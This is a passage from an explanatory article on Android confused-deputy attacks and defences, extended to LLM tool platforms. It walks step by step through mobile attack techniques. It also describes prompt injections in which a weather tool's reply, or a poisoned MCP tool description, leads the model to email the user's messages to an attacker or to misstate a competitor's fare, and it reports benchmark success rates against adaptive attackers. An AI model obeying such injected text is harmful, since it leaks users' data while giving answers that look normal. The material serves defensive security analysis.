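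Verified links require evidence from outside the app, whereas intent filters and custom schemes rely on the app's own claim. But they protect only apps whose developers adopt them. Android and iOS still allow custom schemes, and neither checks who owns one. The evidence also shows only that the app and the website belong together, so a fraudulent company can still verify links to its own site.

### Taking over another app's place on the screen

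Verified links can't protect a user who opens a legitimate app but is shown a malicious one instead. The Norwegian security company Promon named this attack StrandHogg. Promon began investigating after several Czech banks reported money disappearing from customers' accounts.

Android groups screens, called activities, into tasks, which are what the user sees when switching between recent apps. A developer can set an activity's "task affinity", which labels the task it belongs with, and Android let developers use any app's name as the label. A malicious app could give one of its activities a banking app's affinity and have Android place it on top of the bank's task. When the user next tapped the bank's icon, the malicious screen appeared. The attacker could use it to request a password or access to text messages while appearing to be the bank.

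The attack needed no special permission and worked even if the attacker prepared it before the user installed the bank's app. Promon found that the 500 most popular Android apps were all vulnerable. Many of the faults in this section are known only from researchers' tests, but criminals used this one. Promon's partner Lookout identified 36 malicious apps that were using the technique, including versions of BankBot, a widespread program for stealing bank logins.

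Researchers at Penn State University described parts of the problem in 2015, and according to Promon, Google dismissed its severity at the time. Accounts of when it was fixed conflict. Promon knew of no fix for any version of Android when it went public in December 2019 (Harris, 2019, *StrandHogg Android vulnerability identified*). Google's guidance, Android Developers' *StrandHogg Attack / Task Affinity Vulnerability*, dates the original patch to March 2019, nine months earlier, and a patch for a more comprehensive variant to September 2020.

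Google now recommends that developers support only Android 11 (2020) and later, which include both patches. Developers who still support older phones can reduce the risk by giving their activities an empty affinity, but this doesn't stop the later variant.

### Trusting what a message contains

A message can reach the right app and still do harm if the app trusts its contents. Microsoft's *Dirty stream attack* (2024) describes this kind of fault in apps that accept shared files, such as mail clients and file managers. Valsamaras (2023) had already presented it at a security conference in *Dirty Stream Attack*.

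Normally, the user picks an app from Android's share menu. The app that is sharing the file supplies both its contents and its name through a content provider, a component that gives other apps access to data. In the attack, a malicious app skips the menu:

1. It sends an explicit intent to the victim's app, offering a file.
2. The victim's app asks for the file's name.
3. The malicious app answers with a name that includes a path to somewhere in the victim's private directory, such as the place where it keeps its settings.
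4. The victim's app saves the file under that name and may overwrite its own settings.

The kernel would have blocked the malicious app from writing there itself, but the victim's app makes the change, and it is allowed to modify its own files. With new settings, the app might send the user's login tokens to the attacker's server. IT Brew's *What the Dirty Stream vulnerability pattern means for Android users* (2024) quotes Microsoft's Michael Peck, who considered the pattern notable because it bypassed the Android sandbox's protection.

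Microsoft found the fault in several apps with more than four billion installations in total. One was Xiaomi's File Manager, which had over a billion. Its developers had included a check to keep incoming files out of its private directory, but the check was designed for ordinary file paths and always accepted content provider addresses. Microsoft's researchers planted their own code and got File Manager to run it. This gave them all of the app's permissions and the network drive passwords it had stored unencrypted.

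Xiaomi and WPS Office, another affected developer, had released fixes by February 2024. Google and Microsoft published advice for other developers. Their safest recommendation is to ignore the sender's file name and generate a random one. Each developer has to make this change, because senders may legitimately choose file names and only the receiving app's developer knows where the app will use them.

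A developer can export a component without writing it. In a more recent case, Microsoft (2026) examined EngageSDK, a package of ready-made code that developers add to their apps to handle notifications. The package also added an exported activity to the app's manifest. Developers who read only their own version of the manifest could miss this activity, because it appeared only in the final version that Android's tools produce when they build the app.

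That activity took instructions from any incoming intent, built a new intent from them and sent it under its own app's identity. An attacker could use the app as a confused deputy, making it grant them lasting access to its private data. Apps containing the package had over 50 million installations, and cryptocurrency wallets accounted for more than 30 million of them.

Android 12's compulsory declaration couldn't catch this, because the package already included the declaration. Android 12 also introduced a warning for apps that extract an intent from another intent and launch it, but the Android Developers guide describes the warning as a debugging feature that developers have to turn on.

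Microsoft reported the fault in April 2025. That November, EngageLab, which makes the package, released a corrected version that no longer exports the activity. The vulnerable apps Microsoft had detected are no longer on Google Play, and Android has added protection for users who had already installed one. Neither company knew of any attacks that had used the fault.

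## How did apps borrow permissions they lacked?

EngageSDK let an attacker act with the authority of whatever app contained it. Felt and colleagues had described the general problem in 2011 and named it permission re-delegation. An app without a permission (the requester) sends a message to an app that has it (the confused deputy) and gets that app to carry out the protected operation. Android allows the operation because the deputy, which makes the final request, holds the permission.

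The user had granted the permission to the deputy app, but never to the app that sent it the request. Developers had little reason to fix this, because an attack through a careless app harms the user but doesn't stop the app from working.

### Attacks through Android's own apps

The team examined 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps in Google's store and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it had sensitive permissions and a service or broadcast receiver that any other app could contact. Both kinds of component can work without showing anything on the screen. The team found 320 apps at risk (37%), including 11 of the 16 that came with Android.

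Some of those apps might have checked their callers in code, which a manifest doesn't show. But when the team looked at 50 random apps with public components, only one used such a check to protect a service or receiver.

An app at risk isn't necessarily vulnerable, so the team built a tool to check the pre-installed apps. It traced which functions called which others to find paths from a public component to a protected operation. The team then wrote attacks to test those paths. Fifteen worked, through five apps: Settings, Desk Clock, Phone, Music and Launcher. None gave the user any visible sign. The team probably missed some vulnerabilities, because the tool couldn't follow every kind of path and they tested only operations with effects they could observe.

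The Settings app normally worked like this:

1. The user taps a button to turn off WiFi.
2. The screen with the button sends an intent to a broadcast receiver, which is also part of Settings.
3. The receiver turns off WiFi. Android allows this because Settings has the permission.

The receiver accepted the same intent from any app. A game with no permissions could send it and turn WiFi, Bluetooth or GPS on or off, each of which was supposed to require a dangerous permission. Android's permission check correctly passed because Settings had the permission, but nothing checked which app had sent the intent to Settings.

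Desk Clock had a public service that played alarms. If an app requested an alarm with no end time, the phone rang, vibrated and stayed awake until the user killed the clock's process.

Felt and colleagues wrote that the Android team had confirmed and fixed several of the faults. Three years later, Backes, Bugiel and Gerling wrote in *Scippa* that the faults in broadcast receivers were still present in Android 4.2.2. They suspected that Google had no convenient fix. A receiver couldn't identify an intent's sender, so Google would have had to create a new permission for each privileged receiver.

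### Shrinking the deputy's permissions

Felt and colleagues wanted a defence that worked even if developers did nothing. Their proposal, IPC Inspection, reduces an app's permissions when it receives a message from another app:

P(recipient) becomes P(recipient) ∩ P(sender)

Here P is the set of permissions an app currently has, and ∩ keeps only those that both apps have. The sender's permissions don't change. The recipient never regains a lost permission while it keeps running.

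Suppose a phone has a torch app, a map app that can text someone the user's location, and a messaging app. The torch contacts the map, which then contacts the messaging app:

| | Torch | Map | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2: camera, internet | 3: internet, location, texting | 4: internet, location, texting, contacts |
| After the torch contacts the map | 2: unchanged | 1: internet | 4: unchanged |
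| After the map contacts the messaging app | 2: unchanged | 1: internet | 1: internet |

The messaging app now can't send a text, even though the torch never contacted it directly. If the user had opened the map and shared a location from there, the torch would not have been involved, and the messaging app would have kept three permissions, including texting.

The team did not want to rely on developers, so it rejected capabilities, the solution Hardy had preferred. With capabilities, a deputy could ask each requester for a token and use it to perform the protected operation. But a careless developer might have the deputy use its own token instead, which would bring the problem back.

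Reducing an app's permissions could interrupt someone who was using it. If the user was writing a text when the torch app's request arrived, the messaging app could no longer send it. IPC Inspection therefore starts a new instance, a second running copy of the app, to handle the request, and removes permissions only from that copy. If the requester already has all of the deputy's permissions, there is nothing to remove and the existing copy can handle the request.

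Some apps can't run as two copies at once, such as a music player that has to keep track of one playlist. A developer could declare such an app a singleton, but each message from a less privileged app would then reduce the permissions of the only copy. A malicious app could disable the singleton by sending it messages. The team therefore let developers refuse messages from apps that lacked certain permissions.

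Replies were an exception to the rule. Beer Cloud, an app that found bars serving a particular beer, opened a separate barcode scanner app and received the product code in reply. It then sent the code and the user's location to its server. The scanner had no location permission, so if the rule had covered replies, Beer Cloud would have lost its location permission when it received the code.

Felt and colleagues acknowledged that this exception left a gap: a malicious app could send back a reply that led the requester to do something harmful. They considered this uncommon on phones, but an LLM tool's results are also replies, and they can contain prompt injections.

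### What the rule would have broken

The team's modified version of Android blocked all the attacks they had found, but it would also have required some legitimate apps to request extra permissions. Beer Cloud would have needed the camera permission, because the scanner used the camera. Blackmoon File Browser, which shared files through Gmail, would have needed internet access. ScrobbleDroid, which posted the user's recently played songs on a website, would have needed four more permissions to contact the Music app's playback service. That service didn't use all four, but other parts of the Music app did.

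A rule meant to limit permissions would have made developers ask for more. The researchers suggested asking the user to lend the requester a permission for the current task. Their version of Android recorded which requester had caused each refusal so that a prompt could name the requester, but they didn't build the prompt.

The team tested 20 random apps to see how many developers would have to change something. Eleven offered functions to other apps on purpose, used other apps' functions, or both, and their developers might have had to make small changes. Four exposed functions by accident, including one that would update itself from any file another app named. IPC Inspection would have stopped other apps from borrowing permissions through the functions exposed by accident, with no work by the developers.

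In 2012, Bugiel, Davi and colleagues objected in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* that apps that unexpectedly lost a permission would probably crash, because developers assumed that permissions granted at installation would remain. (This became less of a problem after Android 6.0, when apps had to start handling refusals.) They also objected that running several copies of an app would slow the phone, and that the copies shared the same files, so one with few permissions could pass information to one with more. Felt and colleagues had assumed that copies of the same app wouldn't attack each other.

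IPC Inspection also restricted only an app's new actions and reads. If the map app had already saved the user's location, it could still give that location to the torch app.

### Recording who asked

Another approach is to leave an app's permissions alone and record who is behind each request. Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, in *Quire*, did this in 2011 by attaching a list of callers to messages between apps. Suppose a malicious app without the location permission tries to get the user's location through a map app that has it:

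1. The malicious app calls the map app.
2. The map app calls the phone's location service. Quire automatically passes along the malicious app's identity.
3. The location service checks every app on the list. The malicious app doesn't have the permission, so the service refuses.

The result is the same as with IPC Inspection, but Quire doesn't need a second copy of the map app because the restriction applies to one request, so the app can handle requests from different callers at the same time. An app would gain nothing by adding false names to the list of earlier callers, because each extra name can only lead to more refusals.

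An app could also drop the list and make a request on its own behalf, sometimes for good reason. The barcode scanner, for example, asked the user before it used the camera, so it could reasonably open the camera for an app that lacked camera permission. But a developer could drop the list carelessly, and Felt and colleagues objected that Quire didn't force developers to comply. Two apps working together could also drop it on purpose.

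In some cases, Quire's prototype relied on developers to pass the list along. Intents also lost the sender's ID on the way, partly because a system service relayed them. Backes and colleagues identified a second cause. An app receives messages on one thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program) and usually hands intents to its main thread for processing, without the sender's ID.

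Their system, Scippa, had the kernel build the list and changed Android's libraries so that the list followed a message from thread to thread. The receiver in Settings could then have learned that a game had sent the intent. Scippa also let senders see where their messages had gone, which could help them detect hijacking.

This added 2.23% to the time needed to deliver a message in the kernel, and between 4% and 27% to the time for a complete exchange between test apps. Scippa gave developers reliable information, but they had to write their apps to check it. If the developer of Settings had not done so, the game could still have turned off WiFi.

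### When both apps are willing

A list of callers helps an honest deputy, but it does little when two malicious apps cooperate, which is known as collusion. Soundcomber, an attack that other researchers had built, used one app that could record audio and monitor phone calls and another that could use the internet. The first app picked out a credit card number that the user spoke during a call, and the second sent it to the attacker. A user who looked at either app's permissions alone wouldn't have seen the combination.

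The two apps could also share the number without exchanging messages, by using a covert channel, which is a way of passing information through something that wasn't designed for communication. For instance, one app could repeatedly change an audio setting while the other read it, with each change standing for part of the number.

Bugiel and colleagues tried to stop this by extending their earlier system, XManDroid, which maps which apps have communicated, directly or through system services. The extension also maps communication through files and network connections, which bypass Android's message system. Whenever an app tries to open a new link, XManDroid checks whether the link would complete a path that its policy forbids. A rule against Soundcomber, for example, forbids any path between an app that can monitor calls and an app that can use the internet, if neither can do both by itself.

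The team tested XManDroid with 25 students and 50 popular apps. It detected every attack they tried, including Soundcomber's covert channels, and blocked no legitimate communication. They had expected it to block some, because it assumes that a link between two apps can carry data both ways. The test was small, though, and they warned that an app would probably malfunction if XManDroid wrongly blocked one of its messages. XManDroid also can't block a harmful combination of permissions until somebody has written a rule against it.

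In *Collusive Data Leak and More* (2017), Bosu, Liu and colleagues looked for collusion among 110,150 real apps, 9,944 of them known malware. Their tool, DIALDroid, first found apps that put sensitive data into intents. It then found apps that could receive those intents and checked whether each recipient lacked permission for the data or passed it on, for example by saving it or sending it over the network.

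Among the 100,206 apps from Google Play, 16,712 pairs did both, but only 33 apps did the sending. One app for Muslim prayer times put the user's location into an implicit intent that 1,540 other apps could have received. DIALDroid counted every possible recipient, whether or not any phone had ever delivered the message to it, so the total does not show how many apps actually colluded.

There are also other reasons to treat the figure of 16,712 pairs with caution. Across all the apps, about 97% of the places where the data ended up were the phone's log or an app's stored preferences, which other apps often can't read. When the team counted only data sent over the internet or by text message, 325 pairs remained. They also checked ten suspicious pairs by hand and found that five of the receiving apps claimed in their manifests to accept data their code couldn't process.

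Bosu and colleagues couldn't tell whether any developers had meant to collude. Malware made up 9% of the apps but sent the data in 52% of the leaks. But none of the suspicious pairs from Google Play used explicit intents, which two apps built to work together might be expected to use. Many of the leaks may therefore have resulted from carelessness that another app could exploit.

Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, found firmer evidence by watching apps as they ran. They looked for apps that sent out sensitive data they had no permission to read, then worked out how the apps had got it. Some used covert channels, and others used side channels, which are flaws that let an app get protected data without another app's help. The apps that read network addresses from the kernel's status files used a side channel.

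In one of the covert channels, software packages from the Chinese companies Baidu and Salmonads saved the phone's unique hardware number in shared storage. The same package inside another app could then read the number, even if that app didn't have permission to get it from Android. The apps' developers didn't need to be in contact. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), a summary of the research in the magazine *;login:*, describes the number of channels in active use as small. Android 10's scoped storage has since made shared files harder to use in this way.

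### Lending a single right

Android also has two ways for an app to lend another app a narrow right, and both resemble Hardy's capabilities. The first is a URI grant. (A URI is an address for a piece of data.) When the user opens an email attachment in a PDF viewer, the mail app can send the viewer the attachment's URI with temporary permission to read it. This doesn't give the viewer access to the rest of the mailbox.

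The second is the pending intent, which runs with the permissions of the app that created it, even when another app sends it. Notifications use pending intents. When the user taps a notification from the mail app, Android's notification screen sends the mail app's pending intent, which can open a message on a screen that other apps can't open themselves.

Pending intents carry another risk besides interception, because the creator may leave parts blank for the recipient to fill in. If the intent doesn't name a destination, the recipient may be able to choose one and have Android send the intent with the creator's authority. Bugiel and colleagues found that pending intents also made it hard for XManDroid to determine which way data was flowing, because one app creates the intent and another may add data before sending it.

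Developers whose apps target Android 12 or later must state whether the recipient of a pending intent can change it. If an app targets Android 14 or later, Android blocks it from creating a changeable pending intent that doesn't name a recipient.

URI grants have a different weakness, which attackers can exploit through intent redirection, in which an app sends a stranger's intent under its own identity, as EngageSDK did. An attack on a mail app could go like this:

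1. The malicious app sends the mail app an intent with a second intent inside it.
2. The inner intent is addressed to the malicious app. It contains the URI of a private attachment and a request to grant read access.
3. The mail app takes out the inner intent and sends it without checking where it leads.
4. Android sees the mail app sharing its own attachment. If the mail app allows grants for that data, Android gives the malicious app access.

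Android can't determine from the grant alone whether the mail app was meant to share the file. A capability solves Hardy's confused deputy problem only if the deputy uses the requester's right, but here the mail app is the deputy and it gives away its own right.

### The same fault inside Android

Android's system services can be confused deputies too. Gorski's 2020 dissertation, *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, examined more than 100 services in Android 8.1. These services often call one another. If an app calls one service, which then calls another in a different process, the second service receives only the first service's identity. The first must therefore check the app's permissions at least as strictly as the second would have.

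Gorski's tool found 15,483 paths between functions in these services and narrowed them to 490 that might lack a necessary check. He reviewed these by hand and judged 170 of them vulnerable, involving 86 functions that an app could call. He reported the 170 to Google. He hadn't built working attacks, and he and Google were still discussing which were valid.

The faults in the total vary widely in severity. Fifty-five of the functions let an app keep the phone awake without the required permission, which mostly wastes the battery. Fourteen lacked checks but didn't involve re-delegation. Some of the others were more serious. One let any app add itself to a list of apps that could use the network and keep the phone awake while the phone was saving power. Another could stop the user from unlocking the phone by repeatedly dismissing the password screen.

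Developers sometimes knew that a permission check was missing. In the fingerprint service's code, a developer commented that the team had left one out because it caused unexpected errors in apps, and that somebody should restore it later.

Gorski then looked for services that gave apps indirect access to protected files. In Android 9, he found 12 vulnerable functions, ten of which ordinary apps could reach. One let any app write to a system log that the kernel would have stopped it from opening directly. Android deleted old entries when the log grew too large, so an attacker could fill it with junk to remove evidence of an attack.

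### Which defences reached phones

Android didn't adopt IPC Inspection's main rule, so an app that receives a message keeps its permissions. This is why EngageSDK could expose so many apps more than a decade later. By 2011, browsers had already adopted a similar rule for location. If a page loaded another site in a frame, Firefox, Safari and Chrome asked again before giving that site the user's location, even if the user had already allowed it. Felt and colleagues wanted browsers to extend this rule to other permissions and to sites opened in new windows.

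Android has adopted parts of the call-chain idea, but developers have to opt in to them. Since Android 12, an app that requests protected data for another app can declare this to Android, which can then check the permissions of both. Android 14 let the sender of an intent share its identity with the recipient. An attacker can decline to do so, whereas Scippa's list would have identified every sender.

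Google went further against intent redirection in Android 16, adding protection that is on by default, although developers can turn it off for a particular intent. Unlike Android 12's debugging warning, this protection doesn't depend on each developer noticing the fault. Developers still need to find other confused deputies in their apps. *The Permission Slip Attack*, a 2025 talk at the ShmooCon security conference, presented a tool for finding exported components that misuse permissions such as the right to make phone calls. Existing tools often overlooked these components.

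Android has no general rule like XManDroid's against apps combining their permissions. Bosu and colleagues designed DIALDroid mainly for app stores, which can compare apps before users install them. A store can remove an app that leaks data, but it can't easily object to two apps that each have a good reason for their permissions and a "share" button.

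## What changes when one model reads every tool's text?

Each confused deputy on a phone resulted from specific faulty code. Android's Settings app let a game turn off WiFi because the Settings developers had written a receiver that accepted the intent from any sender, and they could fix this by rewriting the receiver. When one LLM tool's text leads a model to misuse another tool, there is no such code to rewrite.

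### Fixed code and a model

What a phone app does with a message depends on code that its developer wrote before the message arrived:

action = f(message, state)

Here f is the recipient's code and state is whatever the recipient has stored. The sender chooses the message but can't influence f. If a map app's code can only draw addresses on a map, no address will make it send a text, unless the code has a bug.

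An LLM platform gets its next step from the model:

call = M(request, descriptions, results)

The model's input consists of the user's request, the descriptions of every connected tool, and everything the tools have returned so far. Its output includes both the choice of tool and the arguments for it, such as the recipient and text of an email. The model doesn't change during a conversation, but nobody wrote a rule into it about what a weather forecast may affect. Any part of the input can therefore affect any part of the output, so a sentence from the weather tool can change who receives an email.

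Users sometimes want one tool's output to affect another tool. If someone asks the assistant to email a colleague if it is going to rain, the forecast has to affect what the mail tool does. Wu and colleagues argue that developers therefore can't just put LLM apps in sandboxes with little outside access. The apps often need to know what the user said earlier and what other apps can do. They also communicate in ordinary language, which is much harder to check automatically than the fixed fields of a programming interface.

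### Noninterference

The property that is missing here is called noninterference, a term that the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It means that changing one party's input leaves another party's behaviour unchanged. For the weather and mail tools, it would require that for any two weather results w and w′:

mail calls in M(request, descriptions, w) = mail calls in M(request, descriptions, w′)

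A tester could look for a violation by running the same request twice, changing only the weather tool's reply, and comparing the calls to the mail tool. Model output is usually partly random, so the tester would need to run each version many times and compare how often each call occurred.

On a phone, a change in one app normally has no effect on another unless a developer has opened a way for it to do so. This noninterference is incomplete, since apps send each other intents and some have passed data through covert channels. On an LLM platform, tools can influence one another by default, and preventing this takes extra work.

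Running each tool in a separate process stops the weather tool from reading the mail tool's memory or files. That is useful for other reasons, but it doesn't provide noninterference, because the platform still adds the weather tool's reply to the context and M still reads it before choosing the next call.

Tools can interfere with each other even without an attacker. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who installs a fiction-writing app that instructs the model to be imaginative, and then a symptom-diagnosis app that instructs it to be objective. The model has to reconcile the two instructions and may give worse answers in both roles. Two phone apps with the same purposes could be installed on one phone without affecting each other.

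### The umbrella question under attack

The user with the three tools asks for a summary of today's mail and whether to take an umbrella. Suppose that the user has already allowed the mail tool to send messages without asking each time. An attack could go like this:

1. The platform puts the user's question and the descriptions of the weather, mail and notes tools into the context.
2. The model calls the mail tool to read today's messages, and the platform adds them to the context.
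3. The model calls the weather tool with the name of the user's town.
4. The weather tool returns a correct forecast. The reply also contains a passage, written to look like part of the task, that asks for the day's messages to go to an outside address.
5. The platform adds the whole reply to the context and runs the model again. The model treats the passage as an instruction and requests a call to the mail tool, with the outside address as recipient and the messages as text.
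6. The platform carries out the call, and the mail tool sends the messages from the user's account.
7. The model summarises the mail and recommends an umbrella.

The user gets good answers to both questions. Nothing reveals the attack unless the model mentions the extra email or the user checks the sent mail folder.

The weather tool's developer may be innocent. The passage could have come from the forecasting service, or from anyone able to add text to the data the service repeats. A stranger could also have put it in one of today's emails, without using the weather tool.

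Suppose, too, that the platform had copied all the main checks from phones:

| Check | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes and private files | The weather tool never touched the mail tool's memory or files | Pass |
| Filter on system calls | The weather tool made only ordinary network requests | Pass |
| Code signatures | Nobody had altered either tool's code | Pass |
| Weather tool's permissions | It used the network, as the user had allowed | Pass |
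| Sender's identity | The reply really came from the weather tool, and the call to the mail tool really came from the platform | Pass |
| Named recipient | The call named the mail tool, so no other tool could intercept it | Pass |
| Format of the message | The call contained a valid address and some text | Pass |
| Mail tool's permissions | It sent an email, as the user had allowed | Pass |

Each check determines whether a principal is allowed to do what it is doing, and here every principal is allowed. The user allowed the mail tool to send email for the user's own purposes. None of the checks determines whose text led to the call, and the model's output doesn't reliably contain that information.

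A list of callers like the one in Quire wouldn't reveal the weather tool's influence on the email either. The weather tool never called the mail tool, directly or indirectly. It only replied to a request from the platform, so the email's list of callers would contain the platform and perhaps the user. Felt and colleagues' rule for reducing permissions wouldn't have helped, because it exempted replies, which are the usual way for a tool to influence what happens next on an LLM platform.

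### The effect of an unused description

A tool can influence a conversation before it returns any results, because the platform usually loads the tool's description at the start. In the formula, the description is already one of M's inputs when the model makes its first choice.

Wu and colleagues describe how a dishonest ride-sharing app could exploit a model that reads every tool's text. The user asks the model to compare fares from several apps and book the cheapest. The dishonest app's description includes an instruction to increase a competitor's fare whenever the model compares fares. The competitor loses the booking even though its code works and returns the correct fare.

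In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar attack on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its researchers set up a server offering a tool with a trivial stated purpose, but the tool's description also contained false information about how to use an email tool from another, trustworthy server. When the user asked for an email to a particular person, the model called the trustworthy tool but addressed the email to the attacker. A sandbox around the attacker's tool would have had nothing to block, because the attack worked through the tool's description and its code didn't need to run.

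Phone apps also describe themselves through the intent filters in their manifests. A false filter can lead Android to choose a malicious app to receive an intent, but the filter can't do any harm until Android delivers the intent to that app. The filter can't change how the user's real mail app addresses a message.

### Accessibility services

An accessibility service is the closest thing on a phone to a program that reads every app's text. Android offers these services for people who have difficulty seeing or touching the screen. With the user's approval, a service can read the text and buttons that other apps display, press those buttons and fill in forms. Android's screen reader, TalkBack, is one of these services. iOS has its own screen reader but doesn't let outside developers' apps read and control other apps this way.

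Android allows accessibility services to cross the boundaries between apps, and criminals have used them heavily. Banking malware typically gets the user to turn on its accessibility service, then reads passwords from the screen or taps through prompts to give itself more permissions. One such program, Cerberus, gained the ability to copy one-time login codes from the screen of Google Authenticator. In 2017 Yanick Fratantonio and colleagues combined an accessibility service with the right to draw over other apps in an attack they called Cloak and Dagger. None of the 20 people they tested it on noticed the attack.

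Google couldn't remove accessibility services without shutting out the people who depend on them, so it has restricted who can offer and use them. Google Play requires developers to declare and justify accessibility services that aren't meant for people with disabilities. Since Android 13 (2022), a user who installs an app from outside an app store must go through an extra settings page before turning on its service. Android 14 (2023) let developers mark parts of a screen as visible only to services declared as accessibility tools. Android 16 blocks users from granting accessibility access during a call from a stranger.

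Most of these restrictions keep malicious apps from becoming the reader. They don't help much with an LLM, because the user usually has good reason to trust the platform, and the malicious party only supplies text. TalkBack can safely read out a message telling it to open the user's banking app because its code only turns the text into speech, whereas an LLM given the same message might open the app.

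Android 14's hidden fields are a more useful precedent because they limit what even an approved reader receives. An LLM can't reveal text that never enters its context. But an assistant has to read mail to summarise it, so hiding text can protect only information that the task doesn't require.

### Training a model to ignore tool text

The formula allows any input to affect any call, whether strongly or weakly. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so that the user's request takes priority over instructions inside a tool result. In a typical exercise, a document or web page contains an instruction that competes with the user's task, and developers reward the model for finishing the task and ignoring that instruction. If this training worked perfectly, the weather tool's reply could still determine the answer about the umbrella, but it couldn't make the model send an email.

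The results have improved a lot. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks it considered very strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Some competing models had attack success rates as high as 92%.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The reported rate for a hundred attempts is lower, which suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was vulnerable to others. An average rate can therefore hide tasks on which an attacker would usually succeed.

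Gray Swan's newer benchmark, made with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and model developers, uses attacks from public competitions that had worked against several models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the attacks' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. In Anthropic's own software, Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios.

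Opus 5 had a higher figure, 4.8% after 15 attempts, on a later and harder version of the benchmark. Anthropic reports this in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model). The benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks since the earlier report, but the test setup had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

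Fable 5.1 did better, at 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic excluded models that attackers had targeted in the competitions from this comparison, because attackers often tailor their attacks to the model they are targeting.

### What a determined attacker can do

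The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its attempts. The results for Fable 5.1 depend heavily on the kind of attacker and task:

| Task | Attacker | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
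| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | A stronger Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Using a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Using a web browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

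The added safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a classifier, a separate program that tries to block dangerous tool calls, so an attack there had to get past checks on both incoming text and outgoing actions. Both checks judge content and can be wrong, unlike a check on an Android user ID.

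Fable 5.1 didn't answer most of the requests behind the 56.87% figure. Anthropic uses another classifier to detect requests that could help with cyberattacks and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests. All the successful attacks were on those answers, and none were on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

This is good evidence that newer models can resist attacks that defeat older ones. It doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would resist attacks in all 40 scenarios, because the classifier had removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and these may have been the hardest to resist. The combined figure matters more to users of the product than the model's own record. The classifier, a safeguard against one danger, had sent many requests to a model that was more vulnerable to another, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers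 interact. Rerouting doesn't fully explain the result for Opus 5, where the stronger attacker succeeded on 90.93% of attempts, including some that Opus 5 had answered itself.

Anthropic considers these tests more favourable to the attacker than real conditions. Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target's tools are set up, and 200 attempts might attract attention. These are fair points, but many people use the same few assistants with the same popular tools, so an attacker can buy access to one of those assistants, practise in private and send only the attack that works.

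The attacker can also send the same text to many people. Anthropic gives the example of an email, sent to a thousand inboxes at once, that tells each reader's assistant to forward internal messages. If 0.1% of these attempts succeeded, the attacker would still compromise about one inbox, and might not care whose it was.

Other recent results also vary with how the attack arrives. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when attackers typed instructions into the chat, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates for attacks through tools and outside content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports resistance similar to or better than that of Opus 5 on every injection test. Cheaper models have improved too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec,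 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and the mid-priced Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly when operating a computer through the screen.

### Why falling rates may not settle the matter

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection differs in kind from SQL injection, even if fewer attacks succeed. Keeping commands and data apart protects a database whatever an attacker types, whereas training only gives a model a strong tendency to ignore instructions in tool results.

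For the same reason, David C warns against relying on filters that search for known phrases, since an attacker can always reword an instruction.

The argument is weaker as a prediction of how often attacks will succeed. A model that only predicts the next token can still learn to treat tool results as data almost every time, and the differences between models on the same benchmark show how much training matters. Nothing about how LLMs work sets a minimum attack success rate, whether 1% or one in a million. Defences can also be useful without being perfect. Banks accept some fraud, and companies let employees read email even though some will fall for phishing.

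David C's argument does rule out drawing a guarantee from test results. A programmer can confirm that a database keeps commands and data apart by examining how the program sends them. With a model, testers can only try many inputs, and the stronger version of Shade shows how much the results can change when the attacks are stronger. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

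David C also worries about timing. Attackers were exploiting SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. It took about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the problem rare. Companies are now adding LLMs to most kinds of software, and this time there may be no complete fix to adopt later.

He advises judging a system by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. For the umbrella question, this means assuming that whoever writes the forecast can send email from the user's account. The user asked only for a summary and a forecast, so the platform could have left the mail tool's sending function out of that conversation. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, an LLM may be the wrong choice. He also recommends recording failed tool calls, because attackers often need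 several attempts and the early ones may be visible.

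## What does a sandbox around each LLM tool stop?

Following David C's advice to assume the worst about a system's tools requires knowing what each tool can reach. On a phone, the app's manifest and the user's settings show most of what an app can reach. On a desktop computer, an MCP tool can often reach everything the user can.

### Servers with the user's rights

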